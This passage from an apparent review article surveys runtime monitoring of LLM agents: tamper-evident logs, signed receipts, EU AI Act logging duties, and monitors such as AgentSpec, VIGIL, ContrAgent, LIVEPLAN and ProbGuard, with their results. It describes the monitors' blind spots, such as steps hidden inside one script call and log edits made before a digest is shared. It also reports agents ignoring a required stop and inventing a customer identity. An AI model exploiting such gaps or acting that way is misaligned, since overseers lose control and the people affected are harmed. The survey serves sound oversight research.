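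The researchers found that fragmented logging was the main barrier to operational monitoring. Attendees had trouble logging across distributed infrastructure, and according to one of the papers reviewed, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of many agents at the same instant. As a result, a log can show violations that didn't happen. Suppose the refund agent checks an order at 14:07:29 and pays at 14:07:31, but the payment company's clock is four seconds slow. A log merged by time would put the refund at 14:07:27, before the check. The retailer can avoid this by sending the run number with every call and having the gateway number the steps, so that nobody has to infer their sequence from clocks.

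Attendees also said they lacked methods for using the records. They had no standard to measure their monitoring against, were often unsure what to monitor, and did not know what to do after finding an anomaly. They also had too few examples from real use with known correct answers. Without these, an operator may have a complete log and still be unable to tell how many refunds were correct. These are practitioners' opinions from spring 2025 and do not measure how common the problems are now.

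### A log that reveals edits

Someone who wants to hide a mistake could edit the log. A hash-chained log makes this detectable by including the previous entry's digest in the calculation of each new one:

dₙ = H(dₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function, dₙ is the digest of entry n, and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of text. Suppose the agent refunds $160 for a $60 kettle. With invented digests, shortened to four characters, the log reads:

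| Entry | Previous digest | New digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order 5512 | none | a41f |
| 2. Refund $160 | a41f | 9c07 |
| 3. Send confirmation | 9c07 | e2b8 |

An employee later changes "$160" to "$60". Anyone who recomputes the digest of entry 2 gets, say, 51d3, which does not match the 9c07 stored beside entry 2 and in entry 3.

A more careful employee would also recalculate the digests of entries 2 and 3. The chain would then be consistent, but it would no longer end in e2b8. To detect this, someone outside the employee's control must already hold e2b8. The retailer could send the latest digest to an auditor every hour or publish it in a public transparency log. The outside copy also reveals whether the last entries have been deleted, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. An edit remains undetectable if it is made before the retailer shares a digest covering the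 edited entry.

The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the refund had bypassed the gateway, the log would contain only the lookup and the confirmation, and every digest would still match. The retailer could discover the gap by comparing its log with the payment company's ledger, which would list a refund missing from the log. This works well for payments because another company also has a reason to record them. If the agent had read a customer's file through an unlogged route, there might be no second record to compare.

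### Signed decision receipts

A trace record can show that a refund went through without showing why the retailer's software allowed it. AgentBound produces a signed receipt for each decision. It checks a proposed action against the agent's delegated permissions, a set of rules signed by the agent's owner, and a contract describing what the action does on the receiving site, including whether it is reversible. The receipt contains the action, references to the exact versions of those documents, the result of each check, the final outcome and the signatures. The agent signs first, and the AgentBound service then signs the whole receipt, including the agent's signature, so any later change invalidates the service's signature.

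In Kaul and colleagues' example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires review, so the outcome is "review" and the receipt requires human approval. An auditor with the receipt, the public keys and the old documents can check the signatures and repeat the decision.

Repeating the decision shows that the service applied its rules correctly to the facts it had, but if the order record wrongly listed a kettle as damaged, the auditor would reach the same mistaken result. The method also depends on fixed rules, because a language model might judge the same case differently the second time. The sample receipt has no field for whether a person gave the approval or whether the campaign went ahead, so an operator still needs a trace of what followed. AgentBound assumes that nobody has compromised the service or its signing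 keys. Kaul and colleagues designed a benchmark for the framework but have not reported results from it.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logging and monitoring for high-risk systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification and credit scoring, and some systems in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that assesses consumers for loans probably is. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the company that uses it the deployer. A retailer that builds its own agent could be both.

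The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The article lists the fields to record only for certain biometric systems, so providers of other systems have to work them out from these purposes. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the authorities. Providers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activemind.legal's *Article 19*.

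None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates, also listed in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A versioned manifest would help a provider that relies on this exemption by showing what changed and when.

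The start date for providers' own monitoring after release is less clear. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone this article, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists it as applying since 2 August 2026 to some Annex I systems. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that providers must check their systems against. Article 72 therefore probably has little practical effect until those rules and requirements apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

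### How much to keep

Keeping everything would make later investigations easier, and for the refund agent it would take little storage. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a month, calls the model six times per request and sends about 80 kilobytes of text each time, storing every context in full takes 4.8 gigabytes a month. Storing only the text added at each step would take far less. Agents that work for hours and read large files produce much more text, and having people or models review the records can cost more than storing them. Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that some organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost.

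Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less data. The refund agent's conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes a customer's medical reason for a return. Even with names removed, the times and details of an agent's activities can help an outsider identify its user. The same study found that privacy law and promises to business customers can also prevent companies from sharing logs with people who need them for monitoring.

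The retailer can keep the short action records for a long time, and keep the conversations for a shorter time in a separate store that fewer people can read. For each conversation, the chained log then holds only a digest, so the retailer can delete the text without breaking the chain. A plain digest of something short, such as an email address, is unsafe, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. The software should add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

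Once the conversation is deleted, nobody can check whether the customer really said the kettle was broken, or whether a denial was fair. The retailer could keep conversations longer when a customer disputes the decision. It should also keep a random sample of ordinary ones, because a slow change in the agent's behaviour may show only months later, in conversations that nobody had a reason to save.

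## Checking each action against the rules

To prevent the refund agent from paying $80 without opening the order, the retailer has to place the monitor between the agent and its tools, usually at the tool gateway, so that it checks each call before the tool runs. A log can show the mistake only after the money has gone.

### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that her kettle, order 5512, arrived broken. The agent skips the lookup and proposes a $60 refund. The gateway holds the call, so the payment service hasn't received it yet.

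The monitor translates the call into an event described in the rules' terms, with action "refund", order 5512 and amount $60. Some agents could issue the same refund through a dedicated tool, a general web request or a short script, and a rule about refunds works only if all of these produce the same event. The monitor then tests the event against each rule, using what it has stored from earlier in the run. The amount is under the $200 limit, but the list of orders the agent has looked up is empty, so the refund would break the order rule.

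The monitor blocks the call and returns a message such as "Refund rejected: look up order 5512 first". The agent looks up the order, and the monitor adds 5512 to its list. When the agent proposes the refund again, the gateway passes it to the payment service.

The rejected call belongs in the log, but the monitor must not count it as an action the agent took. Otherwise the order rule's machine would move to "broken", and the monitor would block every later refund in the run even though no money had moved. For this reason, ContrAgent, the monitor Xiao and colleagues built around their temporal rules, undoes a rejected call's effect on its stored state.

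After the refund, the agent must send the customer a confirmation. A monitor can block an action but cannot make the agent take one. If the rule requires the confirmation to come next, ContrAgent rejects any other action. If the rule has no deadline, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a violation if the agent still doesn't send the confirmation.

A monitor can also change a call or send it to a person. If the agent proposes a $160 refund for a $60 kettle, the monitor could reduce the amount, but it must tell the agent, or the agent will promise the customer $160 in the confirmation email. If this is the customer's third claim in a month, the monitor can hold the refund for a manager. The order may change while the manager is deciding, so the monitor should check the call again before releasing it.

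### Rules about the pending action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives operators a small language for writing rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, some conditions and a response. For the refund agent, the trigger might be a refund, the condition an amount over $200, and the response a request for human approval. AgentSpec can also stop the run, carry out a predefined action instead, or have the model re-examine its plan. The operator writes the conditions as short pieces of Python code or has a model generate them.

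The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. In the others, the agent tried to run 364 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 91%. Human reviewers judged 58 of those harmless and let them run. With a robot agent doing household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the robot completed 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6%. With a self-driving system, the rules prevented the violation in all eight traffic scenarios. Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds for the coding and robot agents, whose runs averaged 25 and 10 seconds respectively.

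These results are better evidence of what the language can express than of how well operators would anticipate trouble, because the researchers wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. When OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, wrote the coding rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, its rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases. Some of the rules o1 wrote were too narrow, protecting only the files named in the examples, and others were too broad. One rule for the robot banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant.

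### Rules about the whole run

The order rule depends on something that happened earlier, so the monitor needs a memory of the run. In ContrAgent, each rule's current state serves as that memory. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built VIGIL for agents that load skills, which are third-party packages of instructions and scripts. VIGIL instead checks each pending call against the full trace so far.

VIGIL records each call as an event with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status and a shortened output. A language model translates the skill's written policy into rules, using only actions and argument names that occur in the run. For the refund agent, one rule might be that refunding order x requires an earlier successful lookup of order x.

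Suppose the agent looks up order 5512 and then proposes a refund on order 5521. VIGIL passes the rule and the facts of the run to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. The rule requires an earlier lookup of 5521, but the trace contains none. Because VIGIL treats the trace as complete, the missing lookup contradicts the rule, and the solver reports that the statements cannot all be true. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that conflicts with the facts, which identifies the refund as the call to block.

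Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained a violation. It caught 69 and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec caught 34 and raised 12 false alarms. The comparison probably understates what AgentSpec can do. Its conditions can read earlier steps, but the researchers limited its rules to the pending action and that action's immediate context. They also kept a violating run only if the trace clearly showed the violation, which favours any monitor that reads traces.

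VIGIL's false alarm rate of 10% would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where violations are much rarer than in the test. If the refund agent broke a rule in 10 of its 10,000 monthly requests, the same rates would produce about 10 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Some false alarms came from faulty translation. In one case, the model left out the word "bulk" when translating a policy that restricted bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. A mistranslated rule causes the same error every time, so an operator can find and correct it by testing it on example traces.

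VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run, of which the translation took 4.05 and the solver 0.27. An operator could avoid most of the delay by storing the translated rules.

The researchers also ran VIGIL on 216 runs of published skills, replacing outside tools with stand-ins that only logged the calls. It raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. In one, a skill from the software company Databricks required the agent to stop if its command-line tool was missing or out of date. The version check did not return an acceptable version, but the agent issued deployment commands anyway.

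### Loops and skipped stages

An agent can also waste a run without breaking any policy, for example by opening the same file again and again. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LIVEPLAN, a monitor that looks for such patterns in coding agents' work. The paper calls these patterns "behavioral drift", although each occurs within a single run.

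LIVEPLAN represents the agent's run as a graph in which each distinct action is a point and each step is an arrow to the next action. An arrow back to an earlier point means the agent has repeated itself, and a recurring cycle means it is stuck. LIVEPLAN also labels each step with a phase of the work, such as finding the bug, editing the code or testing the edit, so it can detect when the agent skips a phase or stays in one too long. Deterministic code does all of this, without a language model.

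LIVEPLAN blocks five of the ten patterns it checks for: editing before locating the bug, finishing without an edit, submitting an untested edit, and looping through the same reasoning or the same series of actions. The other five are repeating a single action and taking too many steps in any of four phases. These only prompt advice, because a difficult bug may require a long search. After a set number of blocks in a row, LIVEPLAN lets the action through so that the run doesn't stall. That is reasonable for an untested edit that someone will review, but a retailer could not let an agent exceed its $200 limit after repeated attempts.

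The advice is a stock message or, if enough steps have passed since the last consultation, a stronger language model's suggestion about what to do next. The table shows the share of Python issues that agents solved on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of problems from real software projects.

| Model running the agent | No monitor | Pattern checks, stock messages only | Stronger model consulted every five steps | LIVEPLAN |
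|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Much of the gain evidently came from the stronger model's advice, since stock messages alone helped less. The pattern checks improved the timing of the advice. In one run that instead gave advice every five steps, the adviser told the agent to keep searching just after it had opened the location of the bug. Across this benchmark and an easier one, LIVEPLAN added about $0.08 to the average cost per issue.

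The same method could detect a refund agent that looks up one order five times or denies a request without opening the order.

### What the operator supplies, and what each monitor misses

| Monitor | What the operator must supply | What it cannot express or detect |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Triggers, conditions written as code, and a response for each rule | It has no notation for the order of events, so the operator must program this into a condition |
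| VIGIL | A written policy, a complete record of tool calls, and a way to hold a call | Steps inside a script that the agent starts with a single call |
| ContrAgent | Reviewed temporal rules, tied to tool names, arguments and counters | Harm that lies in the meaning of free text; where a value came from, once the model has reworded it |
| LIVEPLAN | The phases of the work, the actions that belong to each, and thresholds for "too long" | A wrong action taken in the right phase, such as an incorrect edit |

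VIGIL can miss violations that happen inside a single tool call, so what it catches depends partly on how the operator designs the tools. In one violation it missed, a script created an archive and then deleted the original file without the integrity check that the policy required between the two steps. VIGIL received only the call that started the script. The refund agent cannot run scripts, but the retailer would create the same problem if it replaced the lookup and refund tools with a single "process return" tool.

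### Fixed rules and model judges

A retailer could instead give its prose policy to a second language model and ask it to judge each call. Xiao and colleagues compared this with fixed rules on SOPBench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in seven settings, including a bank and a hotel. Written procedures permitted some of the tasks and forbade others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

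| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure added to the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent did, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones, and it stopped more of them as procedures got longer. Under the judge, the agent completed 68% of permitted tasks when the procedure had one or two constraints, but only 6% when it had ten or more. With ContrAgent, the completion rate never fell below 77%. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent started from the company's open-source software, so an independent test would be welcome.

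Fixed rules also always return the same verdict on the same trace, whereas a model may not. Over three trials of the SOPBench test, ContrAgent's results in each setting varied by at most 0.4 percentage points, compared with two to four points for the model-based safeguards. The rules don't depend on the agent's ability either. When the researchers switched to a weaker agent, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

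A model judge can cover more than rules can, because it can assess behaviour that nobody has written a rule for. In Li and colleagues' 152 runs, a judge using Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 48 of the 72 violations, with 5 false alarms, and many of the violations it missed depended on the order of events. But on runs in which attackers had hidden instructions in text that the agent read, it did almost exactly as well as VIGIL. In another test, on 571 records of agents at work, ContrAgent beat a GPT-4o judge, but the cases ContrAgent missed depended on meaning, which could not be determined from tool calls alone. These judges are older than today's best models, so a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. It would still be slower than a rule and might change its verdict from one run to the next.

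The retailer should use fixed rules for everything they can check, such as the limit, the order check and the email address, and no judge should be able to overrule them. It could then use a judge for questions of meaning, such as whether the explanation for a denial fits the policy. If 40% of its 10,000 monthly requests end in refunds, this would take at most about 6,000 judgements a month, far fewer than judging every tool call. If the judge flags a reply, it is safest to send the case to a person, because the judge may be wrong and wrongly blocking a reply also harms the customer.

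### Why blocking is not safe completion

A monitor that blocks every forbidden refund may still leave customers without the refunds they are owed. Dantas and colleagues therefore treat the safe success rate as the main measure of enforcement:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no violation / all tasks

Suppose the refund agent reaches the right result in 80 of 100 requests, but in 12 of those 80 it pays before checking the order. Its success rate is 80%, made up of 68% safe successes and 12% unsafe ones. If a monitor blocks the 12 early payments and the agent then checks the orders and pays, the safe success rate rises to 80%. If the agent gives up instead, the safe success rate stays at 68% and 12 customers don't get their refunds.

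Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax* using τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail service tasks with written policies. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, as agents in three setups: alone, with a planning step and a general checker, and with a planning step and a checker that had the policy. The checker was the same model as the agent, with different instructions. They ran each of the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks three times per model and setup, for a total of 2,970 runs.

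The best-known result is that the policy checker intercepted 94% of unsafe actions in one setting (GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks), while in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. The table compares the agent with and without the checker.

| Model and tasks | Success: alone | Success: with checker | Safe success: alone | Safe success: with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
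| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success rates were already below 3% without a checker, so blocking did not cause the low rates. In this comparison, the rate stayed the same or rose slightly with a checker, although Dantas and colleagues list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate). Agents with checkers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The checker seems to have reduced success only slightly. Runs in which it rejected something, with no other error, succeeded 18.7% of the time, against 21.3% for runs with no rejection or error.

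Most of the violations involved identifiers that the agent had no basis for using. Sah and colleagues' audit found at least one in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run without a checker, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The simulated shop accepted the made-up identity, and the agent completed the task. A checker would probably have allowed the search, since it was instructed to approve any tool that looks up a customer's identity.

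The 94% interception rate is hard to reconcile with an audit that found violations in nearly every run. The checker and the audit probably applied different standards. The audit's definition of a violation covers identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state". Read literally, that could include an order number the customer typed. If the audit counted such numbers as violations, it was too strict, and the true safe success rates were higher.

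A fixed rule could stop invented identifiers more reliably than a small model can. The monitor would reject any customer or order number that had not already appeared in the customer's messages or in a tool's result. Sah and colleagues proposed this kind of check but did not test it.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the τ-bench finding as "Very Low", the lowest of four grades, meaning the true figures probably differ substantially. The finding rests on one study of one kind of simulated task. Their search, which ran to 30 August 2026, found no replication, but it found two benchmarks with a similar gap between acting safely and finishing the task. On one, which covers web, mobile and robot tasks, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint. On the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

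Other results are much more encouraging. Dantas and colleagues' system, Agent-C, generates a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5 as the agent, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. ContrAgent's results on SOPBench also suggest that blocking need not reduce success much, but they don't include a safe success rate, because the benchmark scored success and safety on separate tasks. Xiao and colleagues come closer to measuring that rate, using recorded runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. With no monitor blocking its actions, GPT-4.1 completed 46.5% of retail tasks correctly in all four attempts without breaking any of the rules the researchers checked.

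The under-5% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a better model with well-designed rules would achieve. The retailer can measure its own agent by running the same test requests with the monitor on and off. If overall success falls when the monitor is on, the agent isn't recovering from blocks. One remedy is to make the rejection message name the required next step, as ContrAgent's messages do. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, though, the agent sometimes received such a message and didn't try again. If unsafe successes remain with the monitor on, the rules have a gap.

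## Predicting a violation before it happens

A rule monitor can stop a $60 refund at the last moment because the gateway holds the payment until the check is done. Other violations must be stopped earlier. For example, a car approaching a red light too fast will cross the line even if it brakes half a second before reaching it. For such cases, researchers have built monitors that estimate after each step how likely the run is to reach a violation, and intervene while it can still be prevented.

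Prediction is less important for the refund agent than for a car, because almost everything the agent can do wrong passes through the gateway. An early alarm could still bring in a member of staff before a customer spends twenty minutes on a conversation that a rule will end.

### A chain with three states

Suppose the retailer worries that the agent will email private details, such as a medical reason for a return, to the wrong person. The retailer takes traces from test runs in which nothing blocked the emails, and sorts every step into one of three states. The state is "safe" if the agent has read nothing sensitive, "sensitive data read" if the details are in its context, and "violated" if it has sent them to an address the rules forbid.

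The retailer then counts what happened after each step. If the traces contain 1,000 steps that began in "safe", and one step later the agent was still there in 900 cases, had read sensitive data in 90 and had leaked it in 10, the estimated chances are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. In the 10 leaks, the agent fetched and sent the details in a single step.

| Current state | Next step: safe | Next step: sensitive data read | Next step: violated |
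|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sensitive data read | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent cannot return from "sensitive data read" to "safe" because the details stay in its context, and it cannot unsend an email. These numbers are invented and are much too high for an agent fit to deploy.

The table defines a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and not on how the run got there. The risk of reaching a violation within h steps follows from the risk within h − 1 steps:

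r(h, s) = Σ P(s → s′) · r(h − 1, s′)

Here P(s → s′) is the chance of moving from state s to state s′. The risk is always 1 in "violated", and with no steps left it is 0 in the other two states. From "safe", the one-step risk is 0.01. The two-step risk is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.037. Repeating the calculation gives the remaining risks.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
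| Risk from safe | 1.0% | 3.7% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| Risk from sensitive data read | 20.0% | 36.0% | 48.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% |

If the retailer sets the alarm to trigger at a 50% risk of a leak within five steps, the monitor does nothing while the agent is in the "safe" state and intervenes as soon as the agent reads something sensitive. It can halt the run, alert a person or add a warning to the agent's context. About a third of the runs it interrupts would not have leaked anything in the next five steps, so the log should record the alarm as a prediction, not a violation.

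### Learning the chain from traces

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that predicts violations before they happen. It comes from the research group behind AgentSpec. An expert writes yes-or-no tests, and each possible combination of answers becomes a state. For a household robot, the tests might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moves from one state to another in recorded runs.

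Plain counting gives a chance of zero to any transition missing from the traces. ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every transition the expert considers possible. If the refund agent took 100 steps from "safe" and never leaked anything directly, the estimated chance of a direct leak would be 1/103 instead of 0.

ProbGuard also has a sampling guarantee. The operator chooses an error ε and a chance of failure δ, and collects traces until the risk computed from the learned chain is within ε of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the researchers calculate that the household chains need 530 to 100,000 traces and the driving chains need 185 to 1,016. The guarantee for the driving chains is weaker because it covers only one safety property at a time.

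Such large samples can be necessary because small errors in the learned probabilities can build up over many steps into a large error in the computed risk. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 0.01% chance of finishing safely and a 0.01% chance of a violation, and otherwise stays where it is. Its eventual risk of a violation is 50%. If the learned chain has 0.015% and 0.005% instead, the computed risk is 25%. In the driving chains, the car similarly stayed in the same state in more than 99.9% of steps.

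The researchers used only 30 traces per scenario in their experiments, so the guarantee does not cover the chains they tested. It also does not cover errors caused by a poor choice of states, which more traces would not fix. For example, if the refund agent becomes more likely to break a rule after two rejected calls, but no state records rejected calls, the chain will average over agents in different situations.

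The monitor also has to identify the current state correctly. Detectors for personal data miss some of it, so the monitor may still have the agent in "safe" when it is in "sensitive data read". *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper limit on the chance of a violation when detectors can fail, without assuming that they fail independently. Two detectors that each miss 5% of cases will both miss only 0.25% of cases if their failures are independent, but as many as 5% if they miss the same ones.

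ProbGuard does not update its chain while the agent runs. AgentGuard, a related system that Dantas and colleagues mention, learns its model during operation. This keeps the model current, but the monitor could come to treat new bad behaviour as normal.

### Warning time and false alarms

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues first tested ProbGuard in a simulator on Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. The monitor gave some warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. Its threshold, θ, is the lowest acceptable chance of staying safe, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

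| θ | Average warning, shortest to longest across scenarios | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, is of little use because at that setting the monitor also flagged every safe run. The results at θ = 0.3 are more meaningful. The monitor raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation.

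In the second test, GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated household robot. When the chance of staying safe fell below θ, ProbGuard either halted the run or re-prompted the model with a warning about the rule at risk and let it plan again.

| Response | θ | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
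| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Re-prompting reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% (27 percentage points) and kept 80.4% of baseline task completion (a loss of 12 points). The strictest halting reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% (38 points) but kept less than a fifth of baseline completion (a loss of 49 points).

Re-prompting seems to offer the better trade-off, but it depends on the model acting on the warning, and one run in seven was still unsafe. It suits risks where the operator can tolerate an occasional failure, or where a fixed rule still checks the final action.

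### SafetyDrift and its test tasks

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) reports more impressive results. It defines "safety drift" as a series of harmless-looking actions that add up to a violation within one run, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary outside. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert each combination into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

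They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 traces. From 285 of these, they learned a separate chain for each of four task categories. On the other 72, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 traces that contained a violation and 4 of the 34 safe ones. It flagged the violations an average of 3.7 steps before they happened. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 20 of the 38 traces with violations and 13 of the 34 safe ones.

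This comparison deserves less weight because the same rules produce both the monitor's input and the correct answers. The rules record a violation when the agent has read sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible, and the monitor tracks these same conditions as they accumulate. The resulting labels do not depend on what the agent sent, so, as Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge, an agent that removed all the private details before emailing a summary could still count as a violator. The model judge had to match these labels without being given the rules, so some of its "errors" may have been sound judgements.

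The other reason is that Dhodapkar and Pishori built opportunities for a violation into the tasks, and the results depended heavily on the category.

| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

The monitor receives the category of each task. A rule that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every run in the first two categories would catch 180 of the 186 violations and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs. At the same rates, it would flag about 37 of the 38 violations and 4 of the 34 safe runs in the test set, which matches the monitor's results. The chain may still time its alarms better than this rule, but Dhodapkar and Pishori did not compare the two.

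Another of their results fits this explanation. Statistical tests rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one, and a chain that also used the previous level predicted the next one correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the simpler chain. Yet a monitor built on the better chain caught and flagged runs at exactly the same rates. If the monitor's results depend mostly on the category, tracking the agent more accurately would make little difference.

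Simple rules also do well on other tests. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer service agents that fail without raising an error, mostly by giving up. It measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that read the model's internal activations scored 0.787, while counting the steps scored 0.716. An operator considering a predictive monitor should first test how well task type and run length predict the same outcome.

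SafetyDrift's most alarming claim is that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. This is because its chain has no "finished" state and every level has some route to "violated", which no run can leave, so a run that goes on forever must end up there. The three-state chain above has the same property. If half of the 0.80 in its second row went to a "finished" state instead, an agent at "sensitive data read" would have a 0.40 chance of staying, 0.40 of finishing and 0.20 of leaking at each step. The eventual risk would fall from 100% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.40), or one third, and the five-step risk would fall from 67% to 33%. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that real agents complete their tasks and stop, and they recommend using the risk over the expected length of the task. That figure will still be too high if the chain has no "finished" state.

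### How early the signs appear

Early in a run, there may be nothing to base a prediction on. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five models stated their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Their confidence at the end of a run separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal the study tested averaged above 0.60. The models often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early doubts concerned lines of search they later dropped.

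Prediction worked better on command-line tasks, where actions leave lasting changes. The halfway scores of three models on these tasks ranged from 0.66 to 0.78. Refunds resemble these tasks more than research, because the retailer cannot simply abandon a payment. For research agents, restarting a doubtful run after it had finished worked better than interrupting it midway, but the retailer doesn't have that option once the money has gone.

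An operator can also let software learn the states. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on traces labelled only with the final success or failure. With a threshold meant to flag 10% of successful runs, it caught 56% to 93% of failed runs on average, depending on the benchmark. Training it to look further ahead produced earlier alarms but caught fewer failures on some benchmarks. Predicting failure is also different from predicting a violation. Of 265 retail service runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 had broken a rule about using tools.

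A good detection score does not show that the alarms come early. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied language models that get stuck repeating themselves. A rule that fired only when a response reached its length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, even though it fired too late to prevent the failure. They propose fixing the threshold on one set of runs, applying it unchanged to another, and measuring when each alarm came relative to the start of the failure. They also compare the monitor with random alarms, some of which will be early by chance.

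### Why most alarms are false

More than half of the runs in SafetyDrift's test set contained a violation, and 36 of the monitor's 40 alarms were correct. Suppose that in ordinary use only 100 of 10,000 runs contain a violation, and the monitor's error rates stay the same.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe runs | 1,165 | 8,735 | 9,900 |

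Only 95 of the 1,260 alarms, or about 7.5%, are true. This share is the monitor's precision. In general,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

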